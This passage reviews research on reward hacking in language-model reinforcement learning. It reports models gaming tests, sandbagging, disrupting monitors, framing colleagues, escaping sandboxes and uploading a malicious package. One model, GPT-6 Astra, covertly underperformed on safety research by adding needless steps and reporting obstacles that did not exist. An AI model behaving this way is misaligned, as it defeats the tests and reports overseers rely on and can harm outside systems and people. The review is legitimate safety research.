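Across the four arms, the effect came almost entirely from combining the contaminated demonstrations with the open loophole. The loophole alone led Qwen2.5-7B to learn essentially no hacking. After the demonstrations alone, the model's hacking rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, so a developer who tested it between the stages would have found nothing wrong.

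The result depends heavily on the model. Two of the eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, so cleaning the demonstrations might not have protected them. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack even after the contaminated demonstrations.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Models generally started hacking earlier when more of the demonstrations were hacks. In two of the three models, the hacking rate also leveled off lowest in the 5% arm, at 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The experiment had no 0% arm, but the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. In the 5% arm for Qwen2.5-3B, the 1,900 honest demonstrations may therefore have reduced hacking more than the 100 hacks increased it.

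Removing every hack from the early data may not prevent later hacking. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the incorrect one. It special-cased that test 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked more than the original. The same procedure reduced hacking when they kept the instruction during training.

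The researchers' explanation is that the training reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. In 32% of the examples, the model said it intended to pass the tests, then solved the problem properly. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test this explanation, and the researchers agree it would be worth doing. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on the same examples.

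The filter probably worked in *Countdown-Code* because o4-mini had written its solutions under an ordinary prompt that did not encourage hacking. So in a curriculum experiment, correcting the reward in an early stage may leave part of that stage's influence in place if the tasks still lead the model to think about gaming the grader.

### Closing the loophole after the habit has formed

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on late repairs. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three planted exploits. The model could return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, exit the program before the tests could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run. Sustained hacking began around step 164. At step 180, when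 the model was hacking 40% of the time, the researchers continued training copies of it under several different rewards.

They also measured what the model understood about hacking. They showed each checkpoint the same hacked programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what the exploit was. At step 180, judges rated all three answers highly for 74% of the programs.

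When Beigi and colleagues switched to a correct reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. The understanding score barely moved, ending at 0.71. After 80 steps they switched back to the original flawed reward, and hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They conclude that the correct reward suppressed use of the exploits without removing the underlying capability.

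The drop to 3% is clear, but the score is harder to interpret. It measures knowledge that a good code reviewer should also have. Some evidence suggests that the model uses this knowledge when it hacks. Removing the associated directions from its activations cut hacking by 26 points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy. Still, Zhang points out that a rising score does not show whether training created a tendency or selected one the model already had.

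A simpler possible cause of the fast relapse is that the model still hacked in 3% of attempts. At that rate, about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one hack, compared with under 1% at the untrained rate of about 0.1% that Wong and colleagues measured. The flawed reward therefore has plenty of hacks to reinforce, regardless of what the model knows about graders.

Comparing 22 steps with 164 also mixes the effect of the earlier hacking habit with that of general practice, because the original model was new to these tasks, while the relapsing one had trained on them for 260 steps. A fairer control would train a model on the correct reward for 260 steps from the start, then open the loophole. If that model took 150 steps to start hacking, the earlier habit would explain the fast relapse, but if it took 30, most of the speed would come from general practice.

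Closing only some of the exploits late in training did little to reduce hacking. When the researchers blocked two of the three, the model switched to the remaining one, using it in 49% to 61% of attempts after 60 steps. That exploit made up 85% to 91% of all hacks, so total hacking was between 54% and 72%. With all three exploits open, hacking leveled off near 65%.

Only random rewards lowered the understanding score, which fell to about 0.15 within 70 steps. Beigi and colleagues take this to mean that the capability fades when the reward follows no consistent pattern. Random rewards might also have made the model worse at explaining code in general, and no developer would use them as a repair.

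Whether a model that has stopped hacking starts again may depend on how often its honest solutions earn reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes models that switched from hacking to honest solutions and later went back, with the loophole open throughout. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. Limiting how many correct solutions counted toward each update made both models return to hacking sooner. A late repair that misses a loophole is therefore riskier on tasks the model rarely solves honestly.

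### What an early patch and a late patch measure

Write $M_t$ for the average misbehavior of the finished model when the patch begins at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps. Then $M_0$ is the result of patching from the start, and $M_T$ is the result of never patching:

$$\underbrace{M_T - M_0}_{\text{effect of the loophole}} = \underbrace{M_T - M_t}_{\text{removed by a late patch}} + \underbrace{M_t - M_0}_{\text{left behind}}$$

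Patching a loophole late in training shows how much of the problem a developer can still fix, but measuring the loophole's full effect requires a run patched from the start.

The answer also depends on which outcome $M$ measures. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, if $M$ is the hacking rate under the correct reward, $M_T$ is about 65% and $M_{180}$ is 3%, so the patch removed about 62 points and left at most 3. If $M$ is instead the hacking rate 22 steps after a loophole reopens, $M_{180}$ is 25%, and the amount left could be large. Beigi and colleagues did not measure $M_0$ for either outcome. Zhang cites the branch with the correct reward as a reason not to treat clean overall scores as proof of a clean reward.

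Developers who find a loophole during training can patch it and continue, or return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic has done. The last checkpoint with little visible hacking may not be early enough. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the understanding score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with high scores and about 5% for those with low scores.

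Those forecasts assume that the loophole stays open. A patch would stop the model from benefiting from that exploit, but the model's understanding of the grader could still help it find others. Since every branch in the experiment started at step 180, the results don't show how early a checkpoint would have to be to avoid this. Finding out would mean branching at several points between step 20 and step 180, patching every branch, then opening a different loophole in all of them and measuring how quickly each begins to hack.

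## Whether wider misbehavior falls when hacks are disabled

Most of the experiments so far measured hacking itself. A larger claim is that models that learn to hack also start to misbehave in settings unrelated to their training tasks. If so, disabling the hacks should also prevent the wider misbehavior. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models became misaligned on unrelated evaluations after learning to hack the company's production coding environments. Outsiders can't rerun that training, so the open evidence comes from attempts to reproduce the result with other models.

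### The UK replication

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion, on hard competitive programming problems. The problems had three planted exploits, the same exploits Beigi and colleagues used in their late-repair experiment.

The models learned about these exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the exploits, such as news articles and blog posts, and then on ordinary instructions. The prompts it received during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking.

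The researchers then ran four evaluations. Two ask questions, either open-ended or about oversight and deception. In Monitor Disruption, the model works for a company that is about to install a system that can read the model's thoughts, and the model has a chance to interfere. In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules, and the model can invent a violation.

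Golechha and colleagues dropped two of the evaluations Anthropic had used. One counted answers like "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and the other required decoding a cipher, which most open models couldn't do. They also replaced the judges, because the original judge for Monitor Disruption classified garbled text as strategic reasoning. Reinforcement learning sometimes garbles a model's text, so the original judge's scores could have made this look like rising misalignment.

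These are the rates for the most misaligned prompted runs and for all the document runs that learned to hack:

| Run | Overall | Open-ended questions | Oversight questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, KL penalty 0.02 | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
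| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The overall rates are therefore about 4% to 6% in the prompted setting and 6% to 13% with documents. (Each overall figure equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, as if the two dropped evaluations had scored zero. A plain average of the four would be half as high again, about 6% to 10% and 9% to 19%.)

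The Frame Colleague scenario accounts for most of the rise. In the most misaligned document run, it contributes 65 of the 77 points in the total. Without it, the ranking of the two Olmo 7B seeds by misalignment would reverse, with average rates of 4% for seed 1 and 7% for seed 2. The ranking therefore depends on one scenario, and two runs of the same training differed by 26 points on it.

These rates look low, but open models' scores on these evaluations may not change much, whatever the cause. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the original method for inducing emergent misalignment, the overall rate rose by only about 4 points.

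### Comparison with the no-hack baselines

In the document setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than its no-hack baseline. The overall result for Olmo 7B is less clear because its baseline drifted. On Frame Colleague alone, both models were significantly worse than their baselines, so disabling the hacks prevented at least some of the framing. The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack in this setting, so the effect can't be tested in them.

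In the prompted setting, most models that hacked were more likely than the baseline to disrupt the monitor and frame the colleague, while GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed. But the baseline had a KL penalty of 0.02, and three of the four most misaligned hacking runs had none, so some of the gap may come from the penalty rather than the hacks.

The two prompted Olmo 7B runs are somewhat reassuring, because their overall rates were almost the same with and without the penalty. The Olmo 32B result is less reassuring, because with another style of hint the rate reached 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with a penalty of 0.1. The researchers noticed that models trained with a penalty more often hacked while describing an honest attempt in their written reasoning, and they suspect that this weakens the wider effect.

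For most runs, the researchers manually chose a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked and evaluated that one. A baseline that never hacks has no such peak, so they may have tested the two arms after different amounts of training.

Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers also trained models with both the documents and the prompts. All four models learned to hack, and overall misalignment rose significantly in three of them. One Olmo 7B run reached 14.8% overall misalignment and framed the colleague 71% of the time. But in GPT-OSS 120B, overall misalignment fell significantly, which the researchers call surprising. Disabling the hacks would not have reduced overall misalignment in that model.

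Telling a hacking Olmo 32B model that it was under evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. The samples were small and covered only two models. But if hacking also changes how often a model suspects it is being tested, the measured gap in misalignment between the hackable and patched arms could be too small or too large.

### What the documents do by themselves

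Documents about hacking can raise misalignment before any reinforcement learning. In the UK study, misalignment rose significantly in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but not in the two smaller models. Anthropic had reported no such effect.

*Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026), an informal project that took a couple of days, found the same thing in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The overall rate was 2.3% in the original model. After training on the documents, it was 6.2% with one seed and 14.2% with another. When warnings that the documents were false were added, the rates were 14.7% and 7.3%. Training on documents about unrelated topics with similar warnings gave rates of only 3.2% and 4.3%, so the increase seems to come from the content about hacking, not the warnings.

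With two runs per group, the project found no clear link between how much a model hacked and how misaligned it was after reinforcement learning. The models given documents describing exploits mostly ignored those exploits and copied the expected answers into their programs. The models without documents never learned to hack.

Disabling the hacks during reinforcement learning can't undo the effects of documents the model has already trained on. A researcher who compares a finished hacking model with the original model would therefore attribute some of those effects to the hacks. A no-hack baseline trained on the same documents avoids this error.

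### A patched control with repeated runs

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran the best-replicated comparison, with five reinforcement learning runs per condition in the prompted setting and four in the document setting. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with tests altered to be wrong. The prompt described two exploits, exiting before the tests ran and copying in the expected answers. A control used the same environment with all the loopholes patched.

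Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from Petri, an automated auditor that stages conversations and rates the model's conduct, and the other two are versions of Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. The original Llama already scores about 0.27 on the nine measures other than Monitor Disruption, so these scores aren't comparable with the UK percentages.

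The documents in this study had an unusual purpose. They portrayed reward hacking as something that helps developers find flaws, in the hope that a model with this belief could learn to hack without becoming misaligned. The models did come to describe hacking favorably, and they held to that view under challenge. But after learning to hack they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. (An inoculation prompt during training did keep misalignment low.)

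The documents alone raised Monitor Disruption from about 0 to 0.9, so it makes sense to leave that measure out. The document model then scored 0.298 before reinforcement learning, 0.432 after training with the loopholes open, and 0.334 after training with them patched:

$$\underbrace{0.432 - 0.298}_{\text{rise during training}} = \underbrace{0.432 - 0.334}_{\text{prevented by the patch}} + \underbrace{0.334 - 0.298}_{\text{rise despite the patch}}$$

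The patch prevented 0.098 of the 0.134 rise, or about 73%. The remaining 0.036 appeared in models that had no opportunity to hack. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise to the loopholes, overstating their effect by more than a third.

Without the documents, training with the loopholes open raised the score only from 0.265 to 0.298. That increase of 0.033 is about the same as the rise in the document models despite the patch. So the same loopholes did much more harm in a model already trained on documents about hacking. The hacked demonstrations in *Countdown-Code* had a similar combined effect.

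Jose and Stastny report significance tests for the difference between hacking models with and without the documents, but not for the difference between hackable and patched training. With four runs in each arm, the lowest p-value such a test could give is 2/70, or about 0.03. The evidence that the patch has an effect therefore comes more from the size of the difference than from a formal test.

The timing gives some further support. Misalignment rose as hacking increased sharply, and in the document models it stayed flat once hacking had leveled off. Prompted runs that never learned to hack showed no rise even though their loopholes were open, which suggests that the hacking mattered and not just the presence of the loopholes. But an honest program would usually fail the altered tests, so a run that never hacked earned little reward and may barely have changed the model.

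Beigi and colleagues also found that wider misbehavior rose along with hacking. Their score for a model's understanding of hacking accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers across checkpoints, and it rose about 45 steps before misaligned answers did. They argue that this lead makes it less likely that the two merely shared a trend over training, but some other early change could have driven both. They report no misalignment score for a training run with the hacks patched.

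The late-repair experiment suppressed hacking but not the understanding score. Asking the repaired model the same questions about misalignment would therefore show whether wider misbehavior falls with the hacking or persists with the understanding.

### Hacking without wider misbehavior

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. They used no documents or hints and let the models find the exploits themselves.

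The researchers designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. On tasks that asked for a compression algorithm, a model would save the data uncompressed in a file, return a short string, and read the file back when asked to decompress it. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began.

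After training, both models tried to hack held-out tasks, including a chess evaluation and coding problems with impossible tests, much more often than before. In a task about speeding up a calculation, hacking rose steadily during training. The model mostly computed the answers before the timer started, although the researchers had expected it to use more processors than it was allowed.

The spread was uneven, though. In a maze task, the model rarely looked for the file that computed its reward, but when it did, it found and exploited the file. More often, models tried one exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximize reward.

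Wider misbehavior hardly appeared. On Anthropic's six evaluations, both models scored close to zero before and after training. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted the monitor both before and after training. Petri showed no significant difference between the trained and untrained GPT-OSS. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model that hacking was evil while continuing to reward it for hacking, but its scores on the misalignment evaluations did not change.

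This study compares each model before and after training, but not with a model trained in patched environments. The missing control matters less than usual for wider misbehavior, because if a hacking model misbehaves almost 0% of the time, patching could not have lowered the rate by much. It matters more for the spread of hacking, because some of that increase might have come from practice with coding environments in general, and only a patched run could show how much.

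### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS and Kimi are less prone to emergent misalignment than Llama or Anthropic's Claude. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that this is the main reason, because both of their models became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. But in the UK study, GPT-OSS 120B also learned to hack in the prompted setting with hardly any rise in misalignment, and its misalignment fell when it had also seen the documents. Two separate groups got similar results from the same model with different tasks, which makes the choice of model a more plausible explanation than Yudelson and Ivanov suggest.

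Another possible explanation is the variety of hacks, though the two groups make opposite predictions about its effect. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models only memorized three exploits, and that a wider range would teach a general habit of seeking reward and lead to more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model with a few reusable exploits may come to identify as a hacker, while one with many learns only separate techniques.

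The near-zero rates with varied hacks count against the UK prediction. But Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their own version is somewhat after the fact, and they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. Training the same model in separate runs with three exploits and with thirty, each with a patched control, would test both ideas.

The tasks may also have been too narrow. Nearly all involved software, and the models hacked software tasks far more than others. But other groups have produced wider misbehavior from coding tasks alone, and these models also hacked more on non-coding tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. The training may also have been too weak or too short. Kimi was hard to train, and GPT-OSS began producing random text near the end of its run, so the researchers discarded that part. Still, GPT-OSS had clearly learned to hack by then.

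The remaining explanation is that documents or prompts about hacking prepare a model to treat it as a recognized kind of bad behavior, so that when the model learns to hack, it also picks up other bad behavior. This fits the broad pattern, since Anthropic and the UK group used documents and found misalignment, while Yudelson and Ivanov used none and found almost no misalignment. Runs that used prompts without documents also produced some misalignment, but those prompts describe the hacks too. The results from Beigi and colleagues fit less well, because their models got no description of the exploits and still gave more misaligned answers as training went on.

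An experiment by Jose and Stastny supports the general idea. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack also tend toward consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. They then compared four models:

| | No hacking learned | Learned to hack |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Ordinary rate of consequentialist answers | Little change |
| Documents linking hacking to consequentialism | No large rise | Substantial rise |

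Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone, but together they changed how the model answered ethical questions unrelated to code. So how hacking affects other behavior depends partly on what the model has learned to associate with hacking. If the same holds for misalignment, closing a loophole would prevent a lot of wider misbehavior only if the model strongly associates hacking with bad conduct.

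The published results may also be unrepresentative. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment from reward hacking had failed and were never published. That is only one person's recollection, but if it is right, the effect is less common than the published studies suggest.

### Changing the environment around a flawed reward

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change something else about the environment. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, did this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three seeds each. (On-policy means that a model learns only from its own attempts.)

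The models gave advice to simulated users and earned reward for satisfying them. Half of the users were *gameable*, meaning they preferred advice that would harm them later. One, who hoped to become a fashion model, asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B encouraged them. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were for gameable users than for the others.

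In an environment where the model acted as a therapist, larger models did less of this harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In a similar environment with a general-purpose chatbot, larger models did more, with a correlation of +0.81. Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the chatbot environment step by step to resemble the therapy one, keeping each change as they added the next:

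| Change added | Link between model size and harm |
|---|---|
| None | Larger models do more harm |
| Chatbot becomes a therapist | Positive link disappears |
| Prompt states that the user is vulnerable | Slight shift toward the therapy result, but unreliable |
| Gameable users no longer write differently | Close to the therapy result |

All the rewards came from the same kind of gameable user. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing when a user wants approval and exploiting that. A loophole's effect therefore depends on the surrounding prompt as well as the reward, which is a reason to keep prompts the same when comparing patched and unpatched training runs.

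Eshuijs and colleagues report how harm varies with model size, which does not show that any of these changes made the models safer on average. They conclude that the therapy result requires both the therapist role and the loss of the writing cues, but they never removed the cues without first adding the role, so the role may not be needed. They also measured harm only on the kind of task the models had trained on.

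Safety training before reinforcement learning also reduced exploitation. In the therapy environment, 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which lacked such training, learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The 7-billion-parameter chat models did so very little. This protection was hard to predict. Three of the Qwen chat models initially showed no measurable difference in how they treated gameable and other users, but they differed widely afterward. A developer who only sampled a model's answers before reinforcement learning could therefore miss an environment that would later teach it to cause harm.

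### How much removal has prevented

The studies differ most in their controls:

| Study | Starting model | Hacks taught beforehand | Control | Repeated runs | Wider misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, prompted | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | In the prompt | Hacks disabled, KL penalty often different | Varied the KL penalty | Small rise in most models |
| Golechha and colleagues, documents | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | In documents | Hacks disabled | 2 per model | Clear rise in Olmo 32B, less clear in Olmo 7B |
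| Jose and Stastny, prompted | Llama 3.3 70B | In the prompt | Loopholes patched | 5 per condition | Small rise |
| Jose and Stastny, documents | Llama 3.3 70B | In documents and the prompt | Loopholes patched | 4 per condition | Larger rise, mostly prevented by the patch |
| *Research note on negated reward hacking* | Qwen3 30B | In documents | Same training without documents | 2 per group | No clear link to hacking |
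| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 | No | Same model before training | Not reported | Almost none |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | 11 chat models | No | Different cues, flawed reward kept | 3 per model | Not measured |

The evidence that patching a loophole reduces misbehavior is strongest for hacking through that same loophole. In the LeetCode experiments of Wong and colleagues, the patch nearly eliminated this hacking.

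There is good evidence that hacking spreads to new tasks, but only indirect evidence that a patch would stop the spread. Yudelson and Ivanov had no patched run, and the reduction in *Countdown-Code* came from penalties, not a patch. A patched control for the Kimi and GPT-OSS runs would therefore be valuable, even though those models showed almost no wider misbehavior.

Disabling hacks has prevented part of the rise in wider misbehavior in Olmo and Llama models. The clearest cases involve models that were first given documents about hacking, and in the Olmo models most of the effect came from the scenario about framing a colleague. Nobody has yet used a patched control to show the same benefit in a model that discovered its hacks without documents or hints.

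## What developers have removed and repaired in production training

Developers are well placed to run the missing comparison between training on a repaired environment and the same training on the original, because models in commercial training often find loopholes by themselves. They also have a reason to run it, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the summer 2026 incidents in which their models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies have published accounts of what they repaired or investigated, but these rarely include the comparison.

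### The return to an earlier checkpoint

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of signs of reward hacking, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). Anthropic later made the model available to a limited group of outside users.

The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the notes also appeared on tasks without such a mention, so the habit had spread beyond the environments where the model learned it. The model also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A grader that gives credit for admitting uncertainty may give full credit to an answer that hedges everything. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these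 habits, changed the environments to keep it from learning them again, and resumed training.

This comes close to a counterfactual run, since two branches share a checkpoint and only one continued with the flawed environments. But Anthropic was fixing at least two problems at once, so a difference between the branches couldn't be attributed to either repair alone. The abandoned branch also never became a finished model, so comparing it with the final Mythos Preview would mix the effects of the repairs with those of all later training.

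Anthropic could still have measured the short-term effect by giving both branches the same tests, with the old loopholes left open, three days after the checkpoint. Its public accounts contain no such measurement.

Even that comparison would probably flatter the repairs, because Anthropic abandoned the first branch for behaving badly. Whether a run turns to hacking is partly luck, as the LeetCode experiments showed, so repeating the three days with nothing changed might also have removed the problem. A fair test would need a third branch, with the original environments and a new seed. (Anthropic was trying to fix a model, not run an experiment, and had no practical use for such a branch.)

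### The April freeze

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and from then on it built tools to catch the behavior. By 2026, an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training. But Anthropic's teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one it flagged.

A separate software fault in some environments gave the reward code access to the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic tries to avoid this because rewarding or punishing the reasoning could teach a model to hide it. In its April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the error affected about 8% of the model's training episodes.

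In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, so the share with an exploitable loophole was presumably smaller.

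The review still missed some flaws. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Other flaws went undetected. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to count as severe problems. It was unreliable on some hacks that look like ordinary work, such as completing only the part of a task that will be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it.

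Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the chain-of-thought fault should have been easy to find. Checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have been enough, provided the person checking knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one case is

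$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

Rare hacks are much harder to find this way. In its system card (a published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. A random sample of 100 episodes would have only about a 5% chance of containing such an attempt. Anthropic found the attempts by having another model review several hundred thousand transcripts.

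Rajan's audit showed that finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a good repair. Anthropic required a new review of each repaired environment, but it doesn't report how many repairs still worked once models trained on those environments.

Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more severe incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that happened. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which a model trained on environments known to be hackable misbehaved seriously in tests, and to a greater degree than it had before that training. This is a good reason to worry about such environments, but the experiment tested the effect of training on them, not of removing them. Removing one hackable environment from a production mix could help much less than this result suggests, since others may teach the same trick.

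### Other changes to the same model

Mythos Preview improved during its development. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally, and nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. The repaired environments may explain this improvement.

Anthropic adjusted training at several points. Its general policy is to patch the root cause when it finds a reward hack, and to add new training data for simpler behavioral problems. For Mythos Preview, it also added several environments that provoke and penalize specific kinds of misconduct, such as taking access the model wasn't given or destructively working around an obstacle. In some of these environments, the misconduct has already happened when the model takes over, and the model earns reward for admitting what went wrong and not making it worse.

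Adding these environments is closer to penalizing than to patching. Anthropic believes that a lack of such training was an important cause of the incidents and that errors in existing environments may also have contributed. It has not separated the effects of these two possible causes. It also has not measured how effective its checks before training are, and it used inoculation prompting as a backup throughout.

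Published hacking rates don't separate them either. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview hacked impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of all Anthropic's earlier models. But the models differ in size, data and almost everything else, so the comparison can't show how much any repair changed the hacking rate.

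### Two branches of Mythos 5

The closest match to a controlled comparison in production training involves adding good environments instead of removing bad ones. While developing Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic prepared *alignment environments*, which teach a model to respect boundaries. In one kind, the model gets an ordinary task that has been made impossible for a legitimate reason, and it earns reward only if it accepts failure.

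Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them. The second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the two differed in more than one way. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

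In September 2026, after investigating four incidents in which its models attacked real systems, Anthropic concluded that leaving out those environments had been a mistake. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while insisting in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

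To see whether alignment environments would have helped, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained another branch from it with a broader set of them. It then tested the checkpoint and both branches on 12 simulated scenarios. A model graded the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 1 the best score:

| Model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
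| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The released model serves as a control for the other branch:

$$\underbrace{5.2 - 2.8}_{\text{total fall}} = \underbrace{5.2 - 4.1}_{\text{fell anyway}} + \underbrace{4.1 - 2.8}_{\text{difference between branches}}$$

The released model's score also fell, by 1.1 points, so a before-and-after comparison would have credited the extra environments with the full 2.4-point fall, nearly double the 1.3-point difference between the two models. That difference is fairly good evidence that the extra environments helped, but Anthropic describes only one model per branch, and the scores come from a model judging behavior in simulations. The comparison also didn't test the effect of removing a hackable environment.

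Anthropic believes that newer models have also benefited from its removal of exploitable environments. In simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in), Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 15% and 0%. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of these differences, but has not confirmed this. It also expanded its alignment training in the meantime, which could explain the same fall.

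Results don't improve steadily from one model to the next, either. On the biased reasoning test, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, clearly better than the later Mythos 5. This is inconsistent with each round of repairs producing a better model.

Repairing environments can make rates measured during training hard to compare. In certain computer-use tasks, models sometimes did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by reasoning that the website was only simulated. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in about 0.14% of episodes, Opus 5 in 0.21% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.022%. Some of these tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments. But a model that can complete a task properly has less reason to cheat on it, so the repairs could lower this rate without changing the model's inclinations. Measuring those inclinations would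 require giving every model the same broken tasks.

### A gap OpenAI could not trace

The Anthropic cases start from a known fault. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, instead describes a problem that grew during reinforcement learning and that OpenAI could not trace to any one environment.

OpenAI researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model at the time, sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it. The model added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese news report on the study, describes how OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting one as safety research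 and the other as capabilities research.

Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the other framing. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports, in passages by OpenAI's researchers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Excluding open refusals reduced Astra's gap only to 5 percentage points. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every attempt in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt, which suggests that the model had reservations about the work but avoided refusing outright.

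The gap was close to zero when reinforcement learning began and reached 6 points by the end. OpenAI had two suspects:

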